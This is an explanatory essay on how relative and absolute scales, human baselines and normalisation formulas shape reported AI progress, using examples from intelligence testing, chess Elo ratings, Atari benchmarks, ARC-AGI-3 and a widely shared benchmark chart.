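# Relative and absolute scales for tracking AI progress, and how human baselines can mislead

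## What makes a score relative, and what makes its steps equal

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by scoring systems, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. People use the scores to rank systems, plot improvement over time and forecast when AI will reach some level of skill. Many scores compare a system with humans, for example by placing it at 85% of human performance or in the top tenth of people who sat an exam. Others place the system on a scale of ability without reference to how anyone else did. Progress across the same systems can look quite different on the two kinds of scale, and any flaws in a scale carry over into forecasts that extend its trend line.

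A relative score changes when the comparison group changes, even if the system stays the same. Testers call that group the reference population, and it might be everyone who took an exam in a given month. In AI work, the comparison is usually with a human baseline, the measured performance of a particular group of people on the test. On an absolute scale, a system's score does not depend on who else takes the test.

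A score is absolute if it does not depend on how other people perform, but equal steps on an absolute score are not always equal gains. The number of right answers on a fixed exam is absolute, since other people's answers cannot change it. Yet going from 10 right to 15 may take an afternoon of study, while going from 90 to 95 may take years if the last few questions are much harder than the rest. A runner's finishing place is relative, because it depends on who else raced, and its steps are unequal, because first and second may finish a fraction of a second apart while third finishes a minute later. Chess ratings are also relative, but their steps are equal in a sense.

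### What equal steps allow

The vocabulary for these distinctions comes from a dispute about measuring loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. After seven years, its members still disagreed about what measurement was. They had been debating a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement. These kinds differ in how much one can alter the numbers and still use the scale for the same purpose.

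An ordinal scale fixes only order. The hardness scale for minerals is the classic case: any relabelling that keeps harder minerals above softer ones is as good as the original. An interval scale also fixes the size of differences, so the only harmless change is to multiply every value by a positive constant and add another, $x' = ax + b$. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, which leaves only multiplication. (Stevens had a fourth type, nominal, for numbers that serve merely as names, like those on football shirts.)

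Temperature shows the difference between the last two. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero points of Celsius and Fahrenheit are conventions. In Fahrenheit, the ratio between the same two temperatures is 1.36. Kelvin starts from absolute zero, so it does support ratios, and the warmer temperature is about 3.5% higher on that scale.

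Stevens also pointed out that a scale is not an interval scale if it would serve its purpose just as well after squaring or cubing every value. Squaring the scores of AI systems leaves their ranking unchanged, but it alters the gaps between scores and therefore any claim about the pace of progress.

Suppose the best system scores 10 one year, 20 the next and 30 the year after, so progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, with gains of 300 and 500, and progress seems to accelerate. Taking square roots gives about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, with gains of 1.3 and 1.0, and progress seems to slow down. All three versions rank the systems identically. If the scale fixes only their order, no version is more correct than the others, and there is no fact about whether progress sped up. An interval scale allows only changes from $x$ to $ax + b$, with $a$ positive. These multiply every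 gain by the same $a$, and $b$ drops out when one score is subtracted from another, so the larger of two gains stays larger. Saying that a capability "doubled" or grew by 40% a year requires a ratio scale, which also fixes the zero point.

In education, people's jobs have depended on whether a test's steps are equal, because value-added models judge teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise. Ballou (2009) explains in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that these models need the five points between 15 and 20 to represent the same gain as the five between 25 and 30. Otherwise, who gained more depends on "arbitrary scaling decisions". If one teacher's class rises from 15 to 20 and another's from 25 to 30, the pupils' answers can't show which teacher did better.

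Some statisticians have always disputed Stevens's typology. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply it ignore the early criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself was less strict than his followers. He noted that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores, and that although this is improper, it often "leads to fruitful results". That seems fair for averages, which mildly uneven steps distort only mildly. It is much less reassuring for anyone looking for a bend in a curve, because uneven steps alone may have produced the bend.

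### A child who keeps pace

School and intelligence testing is the field that has lived longest with these two questions, and its answer was to report two numbers.

Early intelligence tests divided a child's mental age, as measured by the test, by the child's actual age and multiplied the result by 100. *Uses of Rasch scaling in the measurement of cognitive development and growth* (Roid and Woodcock, 2000) recounts that critics found many faults with the scaling of this ratio IQ, and that from the 1940s the major tests mostly replaced it with standard scores. A standard score is norm-referenced, meaning it places the child within a reference population of the same age. By convention, the average child of each age gets 100, and each standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above or below the average is worth 15 points. A child who learns at the same pace as everyone else therefore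 scores 100 at six, ten and eighteen, despite having gone from sounding out letters to reading novels.

The second number has to rise as the child learns. The Woodcock-Johnson tests, a widely used American battery of cognitive and school tests, have one called the W score. It rests on a model from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the simplest member of a family known as item response theory (IRT): statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one common scale. In the Rasch model the probability $P$ that a person of ability $\theta$ succeeds on a question of difficulty $b$ is

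$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b.$$

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds of success, measured in logits. It depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and the odds are even when the two are equal.

Logits are small numbers, many of them negative, so testers rescale them. A W score is the ability in logits times 9.1024, plus a constant that puts the average ten-year-old at 500. The multiplier is 10 divided by the natural logarithm of 3, so a gain of ten W points triples the odds of success. *Growth Scale Values* (2025), a guide from the test publisher Pearson, gives the same multiplier for Pearson's growth scores.

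A reader at W 480 has a 50% chance of success on a passage whose difficulty is also 480. A year later the same reader is at 490. The 10-point gap equals 1.0986 logits, which makes the odds of success 3 to 1, or 75%. At 500 the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%, and at 510 they are 27 to 1, or about 96%. These figures match the table of success rates in LaForte, McGrew and Schrank (2015), in *Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Early Cognitive and Academic Development*. The steps on the W scale were equal, but the percentage correct rose by 25 points, then 15, then 6. A plot of the percentage alone would make the reader's progress appear to slow, because the passage had become too easy to measure it.

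McArdle, Ferrer-Caja and colleagues (2002), in *Comparative Longitudinal Structural Analyses of the Growth and Decline*, retested some 1,200 people aged 2 to 95. They chose the W scale because they wanted to measure rates of change, which requires equal intervals. In reading and writing, the median gain was 8.4 W points a year among those first tested at ages 6 to 10, and 2.4 among those first tested at ages 11 to 19. Connecting these medians from the scale's fixed point of 500 at age ten gives a simplified picture of the scores of a child who is always exactly average.

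| Age | Standard score | W score | Chance of success on a task that the average ten-year-old manages half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 466 | 2% |
| 8 | 100 | 483 | 14% |
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 50% |
| 14 | 100 | 516 | 85% |
| 18 | 100 | 525 | 94% |

The real curve is smoother than this, and one-year gains in the study came out smaller when more time passed between the two tests, so the exact figures should not bear much weight. The shape is the interesting part. The W column rises quickly and then more slowly, and the standard score contains no trace of either. (Even testers can be loose here. LaForte, McGrew and Schrank (2014), in *WJ IV Technical Abstract*, describe most school-skill curves as showing "rapid acceleration of growth" from 6 to about 15, which seems to mean that the curves climb steeply. Going by the retest medians, growth over those years decelerates.)

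Testers use standard scores to identify children who need help, because these scores show who has fallen behind others of the same age. They use growth scores to find out whether the help worked. Pearson recommends growth scores for measuring change over time because they reflect an "absolute (rather than relative)" level of performance, and standard scores for judging whether a child has improved faster or slower than peers.

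A relative score can hide large absolute differences. In the 2015 Woodcock-Johnson bulletin, a child aged 42 months who is one standard deviation behind in identifying letters and words is 25 W points below the typical child of that age. At 66 months, one standard deviation is 32 points. Both children get a standard score of 85, but on a task that a typical child of their own age manages half the time, the younger child would succeed about 6% of the time and the older about 3%. Campagnolio and Schneider, in *Woodcock Institute Grant Report*, compare a six-year-old and an eighteen-year-old with the same low standard score in reading. Both are similarly far behind their classmates, but they struggle with different kinds of reading. *Meaning by Norm?* (1999), a short polemic in the measurement newsletter Rasch Measurement Transactions, uses the example of Emma, who is at the 86th percentile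 for shoe size. She has big feet, but the shop can't tell from the percentile alone what size to bring her.

And the relative number moves when the reference population does. Harrison et al. (2019), in *Comparing Age- and Grade-Based Norms on the Woodcock-Johnson III Normative Update*, took fourteen raw scores spread across the adult range and looked up each one twice, once against people aged 18 to 29 and once against people in the college years of education. The answers on the page were identical. The standard scores were significantly lower against the college group, and the gap widened as the raw scores fell, which matters because the low scorers are the ones who might get a diagnosis of learning disability. (The percentile that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, achieved on the American bar exam is open to the same problem.)

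The W score still depends on people, because its 500 mark is tied to ten-year-olds and its developers estimate the difficulty of each question from people's answers. The choice of ten-year-olds doesn't affect the differences between scores, just as setting zero at the freezing point of water doesn't affect the differences between Celsius temperatures. Estimating difficulty matters more, because it relies on the Rasch model being roughly true of the questions and the people. Roid and Woodcock found highly similar growth curves on two tests with different content and different samples of people, which is some evidence that the model holds. There are also doubts about whether IRT scales have equal steps, and these apply to the Epoch Capabilities Index too, an AI measure built on an IRT model.

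Even a scale with equal steps may not let us compare progress in different abilities, such as mathematics and coding. McArdle and colleagues hold that W gains can be compared both within and between abilities, while Pearson tells its users not to compare or average growth scores from different subtests. Pearson's caution looks right for levels, because each subtest has its own set of questions and its own origin. It is more arguable for gains. A gain of ten W points triples the odds of success on any test, but we can't tell from the formula whether tripling the odds in spelling is as much of an achievement as tripling them in calculus.

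### Ratings that depend on a pool

Chess players have a scale that fits neither of the school testers' two boxes. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it to rate players from their results against each other. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

This is the Rasch formula with the opponent in place of the question. The base is 10 instead of $e$ and the unit is smaller, so one logit is about 174 Elo points. A lead of 191 points gives odds of 3 to 1, just as ten W points do. A lead of 400 gives odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 91%. Ignoring draws, equal steps anywhere on the Elo scale are equal steps in the log-odds of winning. This can be checked against results. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B does the same against C, A should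 beat C nine times for every loss.

But the ratings are relative. Adding 100 points to every player's rating changes none of the predictions, so a single rating has no meaning apart from the others. After each game, the system moves points from the player who did worse than expected to the one who did better. In a version where 20 points are at stake, a 1600-rated player who beats an 1800-rated one had an expected score of 0.24, and so gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points. If the loser's 1800 was inflated by wins over overrated newcomers, the winner gains more points than they would have in a better-calibrated pool. If the members of two pools never play each other, the two sets of ratings have no common reference point. A top chess program's rating of about 3600, from a list of program-against-program games, therefore cannot be compared directly with a grandmaster's 2800.

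Chess also shows the limits of measuring programs only against people. For decades, playing strong humans was the natural way to measure a program, and it worked well because the results varied. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. After Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, a later world champion, in 2006, there was little point in further matches without a handicap.

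The programs kept improving. Suppose people and programs had played each other enough to be rated on one scale, with the human champion at 2800. Against that champion, a program rated 3200 would have an expected score of 91%, one at 3600 would have 99.0%, and one at 4000 would have 99.9%. The step from 3600 to 4000 is as large as the one before it, but it adds only one point in more than a hundred games against the champion. If those two programs played each other, the stronger one would have an expected score of 91%. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against a version of the program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. By the Elo formula, that 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, which is a substantial gap between two programs that would both have beaten any human nearly every time.

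A test is saturated when scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. In Rasch model terms, a human opponent is a single question of fixed difficulty. Such a question is informative while the system sometimes fails it, but a chart of the system's success rate will always flatten near the top, however much the system improves.

### Scores as a fraction of human performance

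AI researchers often want one number that shows how far a system has come towards human performance, and the usual recipe is a human-normalised score. It rescales the raw score so that some starting point counts as 0% and a human baseline as 100%:

$$H = 100 \times \frac{x - x_0}{h - x_0}.$$

Here $x$ is the system's raw score, $h$ is the human baseline, and $x_0$ is the starting point, often the score from random guessing.

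If a system scores 60 points on a test where guessing scores 20 and the people in the baseline average 70, then $H$ is (60 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 80%. $H$ can change even when the system doesn't, because it also depends on the test and the people in the baseline.

If the human baseline came from specialists who averaged 90, instead of from students, the same system would drop to 57%. If it came from people who averaged 55 because they were tired or were paid a flat fee whatever they scored, the system would reach 114% and might be reported as having overtaken humans. Paying the same people for right answers, letting them practise, giving them more time, or reporting the best score instead of the average would also change $h$, and all of these are decisions about the people, not the system. Measuring from zero instead of from the guessing score raises the original 80% to 86%. Lowering the starting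 point in this way raises the relative score of a system below the baseline and lowers that of a system above it. With the original baseline, for example, a raw score of 80 falls from 120% to 114%.

Errors in the human baseline matter more when $h - x_0$ is small. If people beat random guessing by 50 points, a 5-point error in the baseline changes the system's score only slightly, but if they beat it by 8 points, the same error can more than double the score.

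The formula does not make unequal steps equal. It has the form $ax + b$, so $H$ is as good an interval scale as the raw score, and if the raw score is only ordinal, so is $H$. For a single test with a fixed baseline, the curve over time keeps its shape and only the axis labels change. Problems arise when researchers revise the baseline partway along the curve or average $H$ over many tests. An average weights each test's raw score by $1/(h - x_0)$, so a raw point counts most on the tests where people barely beat guessing, which is unlikely to be what anyone intended.

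Human comparisons are still the right measure for some questions, which an absolute scale would answer less directly. A translation agency deciding whether AI can replace its translators needs to know whether the AI's work is as good as theirs, and at what cost. If the translators improve, the answer ought to change, and a relative score changes with it. The same goes for a hospital choosing between a program and the radiologist on duty, or a chess player deciding whether to accept a bet. These comparisons have to be with the right people. LaForte, Dailey and McGrew (2025), in *WJ V Technical Abstract*, quote the American testing profession's standards, under which a norm-referenced interpretation is valid only to the extent that the reference group is appropriate. To get such a group, they tested 5,837 people chosen to resemble the US population. For the agency, the appropriate group is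 the translators it would otherwise pay, working with their usual dictionaries, software and deadlines, rather than whichever volunteers were available when someone built the benchmark.

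## Atari games: scores as a percentage of a human player's

Human-normalised scores became routine in AI through the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play the console's games. The program receives the screen image and responds with one of 18 joystick actions. The console had hundreds of games, designed for people rather than for AI research, so doing well at many of them was fair evidence of a general ability to learn.

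Each Atari game has its own scoring system. Four hundred points is a good score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, but a poor one in Private Eye, a detective game in which good players score tens of thousands. Anyone who wants one number for a program's play across all the games must first convert the scores to a common scale.

### The tester at 100%

The usual conversion comes from Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2015 published DQN, a program that learned dozens of Atari games with a single design. They set 0% at the average score of a player who presses buttons at random and 100% at the average score of one professional games tester, who had practised each game for about two hours. Later papers settled on a reference table of 57 games. This percentage is the $H$ of the previous section, and it has no upper limit.

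In Breakout the table has 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the tester. In Private Eye it has 24.9 and 69,571.3. A hundred extra points are therefore worth

$$\text{Breakout: } \frac{100}{30.5 - 1.7} \approx 347\% \qquad\qquad \text{Private Eye: } \frac{100}{69{,}571.3 - 24.9} \approx 0.14\%.$$

The conversion is meant to account for some of this difference, because points are easy to get in Private Eye. But the conversion rate depends on how far above random play one person happened to score. In Breakout, that person scored 28.8 points above random play. A program that has learned to keep the ball in play can score 400, which converts to 1,383%.

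Averaged over the 57 games, a program that scored 400 in Breakout and pressed buttons at random in the other 56 would have a mean of 24%. A program that got about a quarter of the way to the tester's level in every game would have the same mean, though most people would call it the more general player. A program that matched the tester in Private Eye and played at random elsewhere would have a mean of 1.8%.

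Bellemare and colleagues anticipated some of these problems three years before DQN. They considered adding human scores to their reference points and raised two objections: people often play without trying to maximise the score, and they bring prior knowledge that a program lacks. For example, someone new to a game still knows that ladders are for climbing. The gap between a random player's score and a human's therefore reflects knowledge gained outside the game as well as skill at it.

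They did print scores for one person on a few games, a beginner who had never touched an Atari 2600, but only to give readers a rough idea of the level. It is as well that nobody made that beginner the 100% mark. In Seaquest, a submarine game, random play averaged 108 points and the beginner 156, so the best of their learning programs, with 665, would have come out at 1,160%. In Boxing the beginner did slightly worse than random play, −2 against −1. The best program scored 44, and the formula turns that into

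$$100 \times \frac{44 - (-1)}{-2 - (-1)} = -4{,}500\%.$$

Bellemare and colleagues instead used 37 very simple policies, which pressed buttons at random or repeated one joystick action all or nearly all the time. In each game, the worst policy's score counted as 0 and the best policy's as 1. Removing human players from the scale did not remove the distortion. In Zaxxon, a shooting game, the best simple policy scored about 2 points and one learning program averaged 3,365, which gave the program a normalised score of well over a thousand. That one game added more than 20 to the program's average over 55 games, on a scale where matching the best simple policy in every game gives an average of 1, and made the program look much better than its rivals. The distortion comes from a small gap between the two reference scores, whether those scores come from people or from simple policies.

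The programs were also scored against each other, with 0 for the worst in each game and 1 for the best. This eliminates outliers, but it also removes most of the information about how well each program plays. In Venture, one program scored 1.0 although none came anywhere near human performance.

### Medians and caps

The other remedy is to leave the normalised scores alone and summarise them differently. Suppose two programs each play five games.

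| Program | Normalised scores in five games | Mean | Median | Mean after capping each game at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000%, 120%, 90%, 40%, 5% | 451% | 90% | 67% |
| B | 130%, 120%, 110%, 105%, 60% | 105% | 110% | 92% |

Program A wins easily on the mean, thanks to one game. The median (the middle score) and the capped mean both favour B.

The median and the capped mean each miss some kinds of progress. With 57 games, the median is the 29th-ranked score, so a program could learn nothing in 28 games and still have an impressive median. A breakthrough in a very hard game, such as Montezuma's Revenge, may not change the median. The capped mean does rise when a program gets closer to the human tester in its weak games, but it ignores any improvement beyond 100% of the tester's score. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the tester in all 57 games in 2020, so its capped mean was 100% and could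 not rise further.

Some researchers report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which uses more of the data than a median and still ignores the extremes. Bellemare and colleagues preferred to plot the whole distribution as a curve showing the fraction of games in which a program reaches each score or better. This seems the least misleading option, but it is the hardest to summarize in a headline, and there is no overall winner when two programs' curves cross.

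None of these summaries changes what 100% means, though, and people kept reading a score above it as superhuman.

### World records instead of a tester

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) challenged that reading in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* They collected the human world records for 58 Atari games from Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks them, and converted them with the usual formula. The median record was about 4,400% of the tester's level and the mean about 99,300%. Rainbow, a program that combined DQN with six later improvements and was then the state of the art, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

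So a program could reach twice the tester's level in at least half the games and still be far below the best human players. Toromanoff and colleagues proposed keeping 0% at random play and moving 100% to the world record. On that scale, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% and a mean of 24.10%, and Rainbow beat the record in two games.

Scoring programs against the human world record is a fair correction to the word "superhuman", which is a claim about the best people and not about one tester with two hours' practice. But the scale has problems as a general yardstick. In a game where the record is 4,400% of the tester's level, the tester is at 2.3% on the new scale. Toromanoff and colleagues class results from 1% to 10% as "poor", so the professional tester gets the same label as a program that has barely begun to learn the game. Readers can learn very little from this scale about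 whether programs play as well as ordinary people.

The change also alters the weights in the average. Rainbow's mean fell from 800% to 24.1%, whereas shrinking every score in proportion would have given 800/99,300, or 0.8%. The games that dominated the old mean, where the tester barely beat random play, count for far less when scores are measured against a record, and other games count for more. This can reverse a ranking. The earlier example of Breakout and Private Eye can show how, if we assume records of 900 and 100,000 points, respectively.

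| Program | Breakout score | Private Eye score | Mean with the tester at 100% | Mean with the record at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 24.9 | 101% | 3% |
| D | 1.7 | 80,000 | 57% | 40% |

Nobody touched either program between the last two columns, yet the choice of baseline decides which of them is ahead.

A human record is the best result anyone has ever submitted, often after hours of play, while a program's score is normally its average over many games. Most papers of the time stopped a game after 30 minutes, and some after five. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the programs never die, so the score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, and a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and varied only the time limit. It beat no records with a 5-minute limit, one with a 30-minute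 limit and three with no limit. They proposed removing the limit and, when taking a mean, capping scores at 200% of the record in games that can go on forever. They still considered the median more relevant, because a few games with very high scores continued to pull the mean up.

Measuring scores against world records avoids the mistake of calling a program superhuman for beating a near-novice. It also reduces the problem of tiny gaps between human and random-play scores, which produced the most extreme percentages. But the scale still depends on someone's performance, and it changes whenever a player sets a better record. Most Atari papers in 2026 still normalise by the original reference values, which lets readers compare them with a decade of earlier results.

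### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026, also scores players relative to humans, but it uses a different formula. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to measure the gap between AI and human learning. Each game is a series of levels, and the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The games are turn-based, and for both people and programs, the score depends on how many actions they need, not how much they think between actions.

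As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, the score for a completed level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the AI took. The baseline is on top because fewer actions are better. An uncompleted level scores 0. In the examples from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the human baseline is 10 actions: an AI that also takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. (The last case could not occur in an official run, because ARC Prize stops the AI at five times the baseline to save money.)

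Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI completes the first two levels with exactly as many actions as the human baseline, needs twice as many on the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 100\% + 2 \times 100\% + 3 \times 25\% + 4 \times 25\% + 5 \times 0\%}{15} \approx 32\%.$$

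The overall score is the average over games. It combines how much the AI completed with how efficiently it did so, though one might prefer to see these separately. An AI could score 40% in this game by completing the first three levels at the human pace, or all five with 58% more actions than the baseline.

ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considered 50% too generous a score for an AI that needed twice as many actions as a human. Squaring is defensible for ranking systems, but on a chart of progress it makes steady improvement look like a sudden take-off, as one would expect from Stevens's test of squaring the values. If each new model needs half as many actions as the last, going from four times the human number to twice and then to parity, the scores rise from 6% to 25% to 100%. Earlier, slower models would have scored near zero.

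Critics also objected that the launch announcement compared two different quantities. ARC Prize reported that humans could solve 100% of the games while the best AI models scored below 1%. The human figure meant that at least two people had finished each game, however many moves they made. The AI figure was squared efficiency measured against the second-best of about ten players. The Decoder, an AI news site, also cautioned that humans and machines were not on the same scale.

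In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change in each level's baseline from the second-best player to the median one, without mentioning the critics. ARC Prize said a lucky player could set an unfair standard, because on at least one level players had to guess early on and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level no longer kept an otherwise excellent player below 100%. A game's total still cannot exceed 100%. (The technical paper's text gives the level limit as 115%, but its formula applies the limit before squaring, which allows 132%.)

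ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to the leading models' scores, then below 1%. At launch, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.37% to 0.25%. In the April version of the paper, Opus leads, 0.50% to 0.40%. The new baseline may not fully explain the change, since ARC Prize issued new versions of many games in the same update.

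The change also does not answer the larger objection, because the "median player" is the median of those who completed the level. By a count of ARC Prize's own table for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%, and in 15 of the games fewer than half the players finished. One of the hardest games, code-named sp80, has six levels. Of the twelve people who tried it, the seventh best completed two levels and would score at most (1 + 2)/21, or 14%, under the rules for AI. ARC Prize replies that its core claim was always that people can solve the games, and that at least two members of the public with no training completed each one. That claim holds up, but it does not make 100% the score of a typical human. Anyone who sets a model's 30% beside "humans: 100%" is comparing it with people who, on some of the games, were a small minority of those tested.

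### What the AI may remember

A second dispute was about how the AI was tested. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported on runs in which the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material when it ran out of room. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used standard settings for every company's models to keep the comparison fair.

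Using identical settings is a reasonable way to compare one model with another. For comparing models with people, OpenAI has the better case, because the testers in ARC Prize's San Francisco test centre remembered their reasoning from one key press to the next.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, which can differ hugely. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that in September OpenAI's next flagship model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only notes that it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, traced how a comparison of the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through her own publication. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, so the like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, still an enormous jump in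 two months.

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, described the result in OpenAI's announcement as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". If anything, that understates the result, because Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The score is capped at 100%, so a model that finished every level in half the baseline's actions would score the same as one that finished in a quarter.

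By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, so the most efficient models were at or near the maximum score. The number of actions has no such ceiling, has a true zero, and doesn't depend on how anyone else plays. ARC Prize already estimates the fewest actions in which a player who knows a game could complete each level, so it could calculate scores from that estimate instead of the human baseline. The score would then still distinguish between models that play more efficiently than the people in the test centre, until those models came close to perfect play.

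## Benchmark charts that set human performance to zero

The best-known chart of AI progress applies the Atari method to a dozen benchmarks and then subtracts 100 from every score. Each benchmark's line starts at −100, the score of an early AI system, and rises over the years towards the human baseline at 0. Lines for old benchmarks, such as reading handwritten digits, rise slowly, while some of the newer ones are nearly vertical. Taken at face value, the chart shows AI overtaking people at one skill after another, at an increasing pace.

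### From a research paper to a public reference

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) drew the first version, with the early system at −1, to argue that fixed tests were losing their usefulness. They wrote that AI models used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark but now needed only a few years. Researchers thought GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was beyond the methods of the day when they introduced it in 2018, but models saturated it within a year. By 2021, models also outscored humans on SuperGLUE, its harder successor. As a remedy, Kiela and colleagues proposed a website where people write questions to trick the current best model and other people check that the answers are right.

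They did not think that crossing zero meant human-level ability, because the models were superhuman only by "the narrow criteria used to define human performance". One of their examples was judging whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Models that scored above 90% on two standard datasets could not exceed 50% on examples that people had written to fool similar models, where guessing gets about 33%. The harder test understates ability, since its writers were looking for examples that models fail, but the gap shows how much the scores depended on which examples were in the test.

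In 2023 Contextual AI, a company that Kiela co-founded, called the plot "hopelessly outdated" and added newer benchmarks in a post called *Plotting Progress in AI*. The chart reached a much wider public through Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), which names each of its 12 benchmarks after a capability. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short scenario, became "Predictive reasoning". SQuAD 1.1, in which the answer is always a phrase from a given Wikipedia passage, became "Reading comprehension", although Kiela and colleagues had written that they did not consider its format representative even of answering questions about a given text. The new names make the chart easier to read, but they also make a model's higher score than humans on SQuAD 1.1 look like evidence that AI reads better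 than people.

The chart's data end in 2023, and Our World in Data plans its next update for 17 December 2026.

### What the formula does

If $x$ is a system's score, $h$ the human baseline and $s$ the score of the starting system, the position on the chart is

$$Z = 100 \times \frac{x - h}{|s - h|}.$$

For a starting system below the human baseline, $Z$ is the human-normalised score $H$ minus 100, with an AI system instead of random guessing as the starting point. Contextual AI used the best result in the paper that introduced each benchmark. (For tests scored by error rate, one has to convert errors to accuracy first. Otherwise the starting system is at +100 and progress runs downhill.)

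Suppose the starting system scored 60 and people score 90. A system that scores 80 has covered 20 of the 30 points between them, so it is at 100 × (80 − 90)/30, or −33. If someone remeasures the people and gets 95, the same system drops to −43. If people score 90 but the starting system had scored 80, a later system that scores 85 would be at −50.

| Starting system | Human baseline | System's score | Position on the chart |
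|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 80 | −33 |
| 60 | 95 | 80 | −43 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 | −100 |
| 80 | 90 | 85 | −50 |
| 80 | 95 | 85 | −67 |

None of these changes affects the order of systems on one benchmark. They also don't affect the crossing date, when a system first beats the human baseline, as long as the baseline stays fixed. The sign of $Z$ depends only on whether $x$ is above or below $h$, so the choice of starting system can't change the crossing date.

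The steepness of a line depends on the starting system's score. Each extra point of raw score raises the line by 100/(h − s) chart points, where h is the human score and s is the starting system's score. If people score 90, that is 3.3 chart points for a starting score of 60 and 10 for a starting score of 80. Two benchmarks on which models gain five points a year can therefore have slopes that differ by a factor of three.

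Height above the zero line can also mislead. On a test with a maximum of 100, a perfect system is plotted at 100 × (100 − h)/(h − s), where h is the human score and s is the starting system's score. If the starting system scores 60, a perfect system is at +33 when people score 90, but below +3 when people score 99. A line that levels off just above zero may therefore represent a system that makes no mistakes on a test that people also found easy.

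Bends in a line are a subtler problem. Rescaling doesn't create them, but raw scores may bend even when ability rises steadily, as the percentage correct did for the reader whose W score rose steadily. Suppose all the questions on a test are equally hard, and the ability of successive models rises by exactly one logit a year. In the Rasch model, their accuracy might go from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, so progress seems to take off and then stall. If people score about 90%, the apparent stall comes just as the models reach the human baseline. Their ability is still rising at the same rate, but it would be easy to conclude from the chart that AI has trouble getting past human level.

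### Are newer benchmarks beaten faster?

Contextual AI concluded from the updated chart that the time between a benchmark's introduction and its solution was still very different than in earlier decades. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put it more strongly: "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever." This may well be true, but the chart would look much the same if progress had been steady and later benchmarks had started with better systems.

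For example, suppose models again gain one logit a year, and people score 88% on two tests of this kind. Researchers publish the first test when the best model scores 12%, and models reach the human baseline four years later. They publish the second when the best model scores 73%, and models reach the baseline one year later. Both lines on the chart rise from −100 to 0, so the second is on average four times as steep.

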